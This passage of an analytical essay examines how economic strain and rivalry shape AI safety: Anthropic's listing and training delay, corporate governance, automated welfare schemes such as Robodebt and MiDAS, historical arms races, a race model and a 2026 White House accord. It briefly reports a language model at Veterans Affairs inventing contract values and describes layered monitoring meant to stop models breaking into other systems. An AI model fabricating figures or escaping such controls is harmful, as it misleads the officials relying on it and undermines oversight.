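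Shareholders in a company worth more than a trillion dollars have far more to lose in an accident than the owners of an insolvent firm, but limited liability still caps their losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in the prospectus that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover the harm. Victims would bear any losses that Anthropic and its insurers could not pay.

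### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purposes are to protect the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

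Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in its own research on making later models more capable. Two weeks is short, but a fault that shows up in that time would not yet have affected the design of the next model.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The revenue lost to such a delay is hard to estimate, but we can get an upper estimate by making the deliberately extreme assumption that all growth comes from new models and that the delay postpones all of it by six weeks. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate equivalent to about 19% every six weeks. Under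 that assumption, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $0.9bn a month at the third quarter's level.

The true cost of waiting is probably much lower. Customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September, and some of that growth would continue without a new model. Chips not training the model may also be able to serve customers. And because Anthropic expected SpaceXAI to deliver the last of its capacity in December, a run that starts in January may have more computing power than one that started in November. That would have made waiting cheaper, though nobody outside the company has shown that it influenced the timing.

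The delay also looks smaller given Anthropic's recent acceleration. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could wait six weeks, then make as much progress in the next six as it would have made in 12 weeks a year earlier.

Critics object that outsiders can't verify the delay. Outsiders can eventually see when a model comes out, but not when Anthropic would have started training it without the new policy. Evaluators inside the company could check this if they had access to its earlier plans. In a reply to Amodei's essay, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but argues that neither is giving them the employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

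The blogger had earlier concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay is limited evidence against that conclusion. It also shows that a newly listed company can announce a slowdown without waiting for a law or for its rivals to do the same.

### Did shareholders approve?

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45. The rise does not establish that investors reward caution, because the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days. Traders also expected purchases by index funds, which buy the shares in a stock-market index regardless of what the companies announce. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that new rules on when large companies join an index had already applied to SpaceX. Index-fund purchases could have raised Anthropic's share price even if other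 investors disliked the delay.

Investors may also have known part of the news already. Anthropic had reported a delayed training run in its October prospectus. If this was the same delay, investors had about three weeks to consider it before the shares went on sale, and on 30 November they learned only its length and some details. If it was instead one of the summer's pauses, the later delay was new to them. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on both dates, after allowing for index-fund purchases.

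### Protection from investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This makes it harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over a safety measure merely because it reduced profits. Axios suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this legal structure.

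Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, allows directors of a public benefit corporation to put safety first but barely requires them to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, and people the company might harm can't. The legal scholars Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021) that most of these corporations' stated purposes are too vague to have much legal force, and that shareholders keep control, much as in an ordinary company.

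Anthropic has therefore added other protections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so public shareholders couldn't outvote the founders on those matters even if they all wanted faster releases. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds this share for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears.

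The founders' control protects Anthropic from outside shareholders, but it also makes safety depend on the founders. They own shares too, and thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing them to overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees get most of their votes on such questions by pledging shares to charity, which weakens their personal interest in the share price but doesn't remove it, since the charity receives more if the price rises.

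*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), published in the Harvard Law Review, warns that AI companies with such structures can still drift towards putting profit first. OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows one way this could happen. Its non-profit board used its full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and the board took him back within five days. Many of those employees had been expecting to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86bn. Loyalty to Altman may have mattered more to them than money, but in either case the board couldn't uphold the dismissal without losing the company's staff.

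Investors without votes can also put pressure on a company by selling their shares. If that lowers the share price, raising money becomes more expensive and employees' pay loses value. Suppliers have influence too. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it through their own models, and their cloud platforms brought in 47% of its revenue in 2025. Even if the trust chooses directors who care about safety, Anthropic still has to pay both companies.

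### If investment falls

A fall in AI investment could slow developers down by leaving them less money for chips and training runs. It could also make them hurry, because developers that can't raise money from investors have to earn it from customers. The effect depends on whether investors or customers leave first, and on how much cash the developer has.

If investors stopped buying AI shares but customers kept using AI, Anthropic could manage for years. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate of $68bn a year and its commitments cost a steady $90bn a year, it would be short by $22bn a year before paying for anything else. The $131.7bn it had in June would cover that shortfall for about six years, even without the money from the listing. A developer with less cash would have to cut spending or find revenue much sooner, so the same downturn could slow one company and rush another.

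A fall in customers' spending would be more dangerous. If Anthropic's revenue fell by half, the yearly shortfall would be $56bn, and the June cash would last less than two and a half years. Anthropic warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. Investors and customers might also leave at the same time, since some startups that buy AI models depend on investors for their budgets.

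A developer in this position can't easily save money by training fewer models. If it can't avoid 80% of its computing bill, as in Anthropic's case, it has to cut the other 20% by half to reduce the whole bill by 10%. It would probably also look for savings elsewhere, including on staff and outside testers. It would already have paid for the chips, and using them to serve a new model would bring in money. A downturn could therefore cut safety spending before it slowed development, though the developer would probably order fewer chips for later years.

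## Employers and public agencies that automate to save money

Most organisations that use AI did not build it. A bank or a welfare office that buys a system has little reason to care which developer is ahead, but it may still deploy the system too early because it needs the savings.

Employers and public agencies often rush to automate because they budget for the savings before the system works. Any delay then leaves a gap that managers have to fill some other way. Most of the savings usually come from salaries, so the people who used to catch mistakes leave just as an untested system starts making new ones. These mistakes mainly hurt customers or benefit claimants, whose losses don't appear in the budget.

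When an agency collects debts, its mistakes can look like savings. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 automated demands for $1,000 each, and 40% of them are wrong (the numbers are invented). Half of the people who owe nothing pay anyway, because they can't find old payslips to prove it. The agency collects $60m that people owe and $20m that they don't. If it paid staff $150 to check each case, it would spend $15m and no longer collect the $20m, leaving it with $45m instead of $80m. The testing rule's D, the loss from a failure, is therefore negative for this agency until a court or a newspaper discovers the mistakes.

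A savings target raises λ, the value of a dollar now, for the officials who have to meet it, much as financial strain does. A department can have such a target even when its government borrows easily, so the two are distinct.

### Do recessions speed up automation?

If a shortage of money leads employers to automate, they should automate faster in recessions. Some American evidence fits this. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, studied routine occupations, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, whose share of employment had been shrinking for 35 years. Essentially all the job losses in these occupations came during downturns, and the jobs did not return afterwards. But job counts alone are not enough to tell whether employers replaced the workers with machines, moved the work abroad or sold less.

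In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) compared job adverts in different American cities. After the recession of 2007–2009, employers raised their skill requirements more in the cities that the recession had hit harder. The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, well into the recovery, and came with more investment in equipment in the same cities and at the same firms. This pattern is harder to explain without new technology, simply by employers being choosier when many people are looking for work. The effect was strongest in routine office jobs.

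A recession can encourage automation because a firm with few orders loses little output while it reorganises and installs new machines. But a recession can also delay automation, because firms usually invest less and spend less on research during one. In a 2012 study of French firms, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that those with easy access to credit shifted their investment towards research in bad times, while those short of credit shifted it away. A recession brings both low demand and financial strain, which may therefore have opposite effects on new technology.

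The American pattern also does not hold everywhere. In 2017, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that employment in industries with more routine work had not recovered more slowly in recent decades.

Offices can rent AI systems by the month, so a lack of credit may delay AI adoption less than it would delay robot purchases. A future recession could therefore speed up the use of AI even if it slowed investment overall. None of these studies measured how much the systems were tested, so they don't show whether faster automation is also rushed.

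### Companies that cut jobs before the AI was ready

Many employers have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 for an article in Harvard Business Review. In the survey, 21% said their organisations had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about new technology than weak sales.

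In February 2024, one month after launching an AI assistant for customer service, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 people and would add an estimated $40m to that year's profit. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investor pressure may have encouraged the early announcement. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again but kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 people.

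In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking team leaders to answer them. A month later the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. It was earning more than A$10bn a year, so financial strain can't explain the mistake.

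It is uncertain how common such reversals are. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted that they had made wrong decisions in doing so. Orgvue sells workforce planning software, so it benefits if employers think they plan badly. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, and payroll records showed no measurable effect on hours or earnings by 2024. Employers who had counted on large savings from those chatbots would have been disappointed, though AI systems have become far more capable since then.

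These findings support the idea that companies count savings from AI too early, but they don't show that companies under economic pressure do so more than others. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar companies with different needs for cash, as Cohn and Wardlaw did in their study of injuries.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government adopted an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, for recovering welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, investigated it and published its findings in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview.

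The Australian government announced that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7bn over five years, mostly by checking more cases in which a person's reported income didn't match the tax office's records. The Department of Human Services had been checking about 20,000 of these cases a year. The new plan called for 866,857 checks covering three past years, which officials expected to bring in A$1.1bn, or about A$1,270 each. At the old pace, the checks would have taken about 43 years, so the department could reach the target only by doing almost all of them without staff.

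The estimate was weak. It assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches were debts, although a mismatch does not necessarily mean that anyone was overpaid. Staff had also reviewed the most suspicious files from those years already, and those files had probably yielded most of the money.

In the old system, an officer looked through the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt shifted this work to the person, with a letter asking her to go online and explain the mismatch. If she didn't respond or couldn't explain, the system took the income her employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it equally among the fortnights. But Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight.

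Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights she was out of work. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, it bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty, for a total of A$6,435.

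In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. On 20 February, one of them, Scott Morrison, approved further work on the plan. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

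The department then launched the online system without properly evaluating its trials. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to bill most people using averages. It also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people use the website. In September 2016 it started sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases it used to check in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

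The government had meanwhile raised the savings it expected from the scheme. In its 2015 mid-year budget update, before the online system started, it extended the scheme to two more years of earnings, and a year later it added another three. Stopping the scheme would have meant removing those savings from the budget.

Newspapers began reporting false debts in December 2016 and later reported a young man's suicide, but the government defended the scheme for almost three more years. A tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but officials never acted on it. The government stopped billing people based solely on averages in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior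 legal adviser, rejected the practice.

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746m to about 381,000 people and write off a further A$1.751bn. These sums include some money that people may have owed, because the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The savings had disappeared too. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff. Eureka Street puts the scheme's net cost at A$565.2m.

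The clearest evidence that the budget caused the haste comes from a later investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal. It listed a "rushed and unrealistic timetable" among the causes, along with a manager's unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the measure on that schedule and at roughly the cost first predicted.

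Officers had sometimes used averaging as a last resort, after looking for better evidence. Both inquiries accepted that two officials who developed the scheme honestly saw no difference in principle between it and that earlier practice. The inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why legislation was no longer considered necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought he could rely on his departments' advice, since the proposal was one of 51 in his budget submission. It also found no evidence that he had asked officials to avoid legislation. The budget process could therefore pressure officials even if no minister told them to ignore the law.

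### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had stronger financial reasons to automate. The state's unemployment fund had run out in the recession, leaving Michigan owing the federal government more than $3bn. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reports that mistakes and fraud at the agency had cost $260m.

Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Charette writes in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted to pay only people entitled to benefits, handle claims faster and eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The Wisconsin Law Review confirms that the state laid off many employees in favour of the new system. Claims were falling as the economy recovered, so the agency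 would probably have needed fewer people anyway.

MiDAS could automatically determine that someone had committed fraud and demand repayment, as well as flag suspicious claims. It sent people a questionnaire and found fraud if they didn't return it or gave certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). An honest person who had moved could therefore be found to have committed fraud because she never received the questionnaire. The penalty was four times the amount in question, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

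The number of suspected frauds rose fivefold. A review of the findings from October 2013 to September 2015, which Charette describes, showed how many were wrong:

| How MiDAS reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By algorithm alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both together | 62,784 | 70% |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found more than 20,000 false fraud accusations in the first batch it checked, an error rate of 93%. Many accounts apply that rate to the whole system, but the agency had not yet audited another 30,000 accusations (Boing Boing, 2016). In a later batch, the agency had overturned about 47.5% of the findings it had reviewed by then, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

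If the algorithm-only findings had been wrong at the same rate as those involving people, about 16,500 fewer of them would have been wrong. Human involvement doesn't necessarily account for the whole difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. It was also a weak safeguard, since nearly half of the findings involving people were wrong.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency switched off the automatic findings around August 2015, after staff reported that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor found that the practice had violated federal rules, although the agency's director had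 argued that she could find no rule against it.

Errors by the automated system at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency were profitable at first. The agency's income from fraud findings and fines rose from about $3m to more than $69m in little over a year. The state later had to return money, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20m settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A federal appeals court sharply criticised the system in 2023 but ruled that the agency's leaders need not face a jury, so they escaped personal liability (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

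Robodebt and MiDAS followed simple rules written by people, and neither was AI in the modern sense. A careful reader of those rules could have predicted many of the mistakes, while the technical faults of a language model are different and harder to foresee. Their lesson for AI concerns how organisations adopt a system and who checks its work.

### A language model that looked for savings

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces, looked for savings in its roughly 90,000 contracts with outside suppliers with the help of a language model. In February, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a program that used the model to identify contracts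 Veterans Affairs could do without. The program labelled these "munchable".

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the program and published an analysis of it in June 2025. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which might not include a description of the work. It also prompted the model to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, without giving it the information needed to do so. The model invented some contract values, estimating that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34m each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

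The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable," and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. One paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments. The program may not have caused the cancellations, because officials were supposed to check its suggestions and may have chosen some of the same contracts without it. Lavingia acknowledged that the program made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output.

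The 30-day deadline is the best evidence of haste. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time. At five minutes each, reading them would take 7,500 hours, or about 47 people working full time for four weeks. The department could have found 47 people, but understanding each contract properly would have taken more people than it could find. The pressure came from an order to save money quickly, not from an imminent shortage of cash.

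### Was it hostility or weak legal checks?

Money may not be the main reason for the two benefit scandals. Politicians who distrust people on benefits might accept a harsh, inaccurate system even if it saved nothing. The Royal Commission criticised years of anti-welfare rhetoric in Australia, and the evidence before it showed that welfare fraud was minuscule. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the commissioner found that this persona made officials feel pressure to cut costs, so in her account hostility contributed partly by encouraging cost-cutting.

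The same Australian budget package also included a task force of seconded police officers to pursue welfare fraud. A government that mainly wanted to punish fraud could have expanded that task force. Sending letters about 866,857 mismatches, most of which nobody had examined, seems to make more sense as a way to raise money.

Charette describes a second comparison, an automated system that the Department of Veterans Affairs used to assess disabilities. Like Michigan, the department wanted to reduce paperwork and staff costs, but its system made mistakes in the claimants' favour, giving veterans significantly higher disability ratings than human assessors would have. Staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings. American politicians rarely accuse veterans of cheating. This one case suggests, but can't prove, that the wish to save on staff led to automation with little checking, while attitudes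 to claimants influenced which mistakes the agencies tolerated.

Weak legal checks also mattered, since stronger ones could have stopped either Robodebt or MiDAS, whatever its purpose. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if officials had sought competent independent legal advice, the government would very likely not have approved Robodebt without new legislation, if at all. In Michigan, federal rules already required a full investigation before a finding of fraud, but the Department of Labor did not formally object until MiDAS had been running for almost two years.

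But the savings target gave officials a reason to avoid those checks. To make averaging lawful, the Australian government would have had to change the rules retrospectively for people who had already spent their benefits. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition in parliament. It would at least have taken time, and the savings were due in the next budget.

Researchers could separate the motives better by comparing many agencies. Several American states replaced their unemployment systems in the same decade. If states whose funds had run out made more false accusations than states with solvent funds and similar politics, financial strain would be the more likely cause.

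The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended safeguards that would help against either motive. It said officials should attach any legal advice on the need for legislation to a budget proposal, and document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from measures like Robodebt. Australia's government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that it had implemented both recommendations. The royal commission also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. Such a body could catch software that doesn't work, which budget officials would miss if the proposal was lawful and carefully costed.

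## States under economic strain and in rivalry

Governments can influence the pace of AI development across a whole country. They might hurry developers because the economy is in trouble or because they fear that another state will get ahead. A state can have a dangerous rival without being under economic strain. But all the strained states in the cases below also had rivals, so these cases can't isolate the effect of strain. They do show that states under strain have made opposite decisions.

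### War or arms control

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in America, which soon stopped all oil sales. Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, told the emperor that the country's oil would last two years, or 18 months in a war. Naval planners also expected their fleet to fall relative to the American one, from about 70% of its size in late 1941 to 30% in 1944, because the United States had begun a huge building programme. Nagano compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and soon seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

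Japan's main problem was resource scarcity, and its decision to go to war resembles gambling for resurrection. In the summer of 1941, a government institute ran a war game that ended in Japan's defeat. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the leaders weighed their options fairly rationally, given that they refused to give up their position in China. The historian Eri Hotta puts more emphasis on leaders who privately doubted that Japan could win but would not take responsibility for backing down. Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo or his officials turned a partial one into it. In November the Americans considered offering a three-month truce with some oil, but they dropped the idea and demanded that Japan leave China and Indochina.

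Twenty years earlier, Japan had accepted limits on its navy when money was short. The navy took about a third of the national budget in 1921, mostly because Japan was competing with the United States to build battleships. Britain had heavy war debts, and the American Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet it had approved. At a conference in Washington that November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries scrap 66 of their largest warships, built or under construction. The treaty of February 1922 fixed the ratio of the British, American and Japanese battle fleets at 5:5:3 and stopped most construction of such ships for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that his country could not fight the United States without foreign loans, which only the United States could provide.

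Historians dispute how much the wish to save money contributed to the treaty. Many voters wanted disarmament after the First World War, and the United States wanted to end Britain's alliance with Japan. American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo allowed its delegates to accept a lower ratio. The treaty moved some of the competition to cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. But the treaty restrained battleship building, the most expensive part of the race, for more than a decade.

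The Soviet Union's economy had been slowing for years when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The CIA estimated that the armed forces took 15% to 17% of Soviet output, compared with about 6% in the United States. In 1986 the price of oil, a major source of the country's foreign currency, fell by about half. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty with the United States under which both sides destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side let the other inspect its sites.

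Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders with little choice. Archie Brown gives more credit to Gorbachev's own beliefs, and other writers credit President Reagan's arms build-up. The timing suggests that economic strain alone was not enough. The economy was already stagnating in November 1983, when the Soviet Union, then led by Yuri Andropov, walked out of talks about the same kind of missile. Soviet military spending also seems to have kept rising during Gorbachev's first few years in power.

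| Case | What was short | Effect of waiting | Alternative on offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Oil | Stocks ran down while the American fleet grew | Trade, in return for giving up conquests | War |
| Naval powers, 1921–22 | Money for battleships | Costs rose, but no war was close | Shared limits on ships that are hard to hide | Arms control |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | Money and economic growth | Slow decline, with nuclear weapons still deterring an attack | Shared cuts with inspections | Arms control |

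Waiting weakened Japan much faster in 1941 than it weakened the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Japan also would have had to give up its conquests first and trust the United States to keep selling it oil, whereas in 1922 and 1987 each side could give up weapons along with its rival and check that the rival had done the same. The leaders' characters mattered too, and three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. But the cases suggest that a strained state is most likely to gamble on AI if it thinks its position will soon collapse and sees no agreement it can verify.

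### Overrating a rival

Rivalry can make a state hurry even if its economy is strong, and mistakes about the rival can make this worse. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two competitors, either firms or states, differ in capability, and each can perform better by cutting safety. The better performer always wins in the older model but is only more likely to win in the new one, where a number called "decisiveness", m, determines how much a small lead matters.

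In a standard formula for such contests, a competitor with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m × d)). The table uses invented numbers to show how this probability changes if the competitor cuts safety enough to improve its performance by 0.1.

| Position before the cut | Decisive race (m = 20) | Race with more luck (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.97% | 65% → 69% |
| Level | 50% → 88% | 50% → 55% |
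| Behind by 0.3 | 0.2% → 1.8% | 35% → 40% |

In a decisive race, competitors have a strong reason to cut back on safety when they are level and almost none when they are far apart. Rivals that learn they are close may therefore cut corners, while those that learn they are far apart may compete less. Emery and colleagues find that knowing this does more harm than good only in very decisive races. When luck matters more, the race is often safer if both sides know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

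Earlier research found that a competitor that overrates its rival may invest too much in speed, and that one that learns it is far behind may give up. Suppose a state leads by 0.3 in a decisive race but believes the race is even. It thinks cutting safety would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 88%, when the cut would actually gain it almost nothing. The risk is even greater if the loser's systems can also cause a disaster, because weak competitors neglect safety more and each side relies partly on the other's precautions.

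The American "missile gap" of about 1960 shows how a rich state can make this mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed and resisted demands for more military spending, partly because he thought the spending would damage the economy. The United States had in fact been ahead throughout, and in September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

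The US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air because it feared a surprise attack. In January 1961 one broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion in one of them. The military might have continued the flights even with a better estimate of Soviet forces, because the Soviet Union did have bombers and some missiles. Still, the flights show that a state can accept a greater risk of accidents to protect itself from a rival.

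Better information did not end the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which historians attribute partly to pressure from the Air Force and Congress. After Washington announced publicly that the Soviet Union was far behind, the Soviets put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had caught up in the number of intercontinental missiles by about 1970. A state that is behind can try harder later, which a model with a single choice can't represent. The race for the atomic bomb also outlasted its cause. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

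### Why Washington refuses to slow down

American officials justify speed mainly by the danger of falling behind China. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explicitly weighed speed against safety, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). When Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on an AI alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

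These statements are evidence that competitive pressure affects American policy, but they don't show how much. The administration favours light regulation in other industries too. Fear of China is also a convenient argument for companies that would oppose regulation anyway. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who used it to oppose separate rules in each state.

The economy gives Washington another reason not to slow AI down. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one third of the country's wealth is in American stocks. On those figures, a 30% fall in the market would wipe out about 10% of American wealth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. He added that without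 the AI boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity might have helped other industries grow.

This dependence differs from the strain of 1921, when the naval powers wanted to reduce a bill they were already paying. Today, investors are still paying for most of the spending, and the government fears losing a boom. A fall in share prices could change that by reducing tax revenue and household spending. No official quoted here gives share prices as a reason for refusing to slow AI, though officials would have little to gain by admitting it.

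### The White House Accord

The administration's main response to the AI incidents of 2026 was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

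Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

The accord also does not mention the pace of development, although Amodei and Altman had both called for pacing less than three weeks earlier. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that it sets no penalties and leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that the signatories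 "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. The former official's larger objection is that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On 3 December, officials and the six companies added dates for some of its measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

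These steps could reveal dangerous faults, but they would do little to help rivals slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, that requires each firm to notice quickly when the other speeds up. The accord's auditors report to the company's board, so a competitor would learn nothing from them unless the company chose to publish their findings.

### Talks with China

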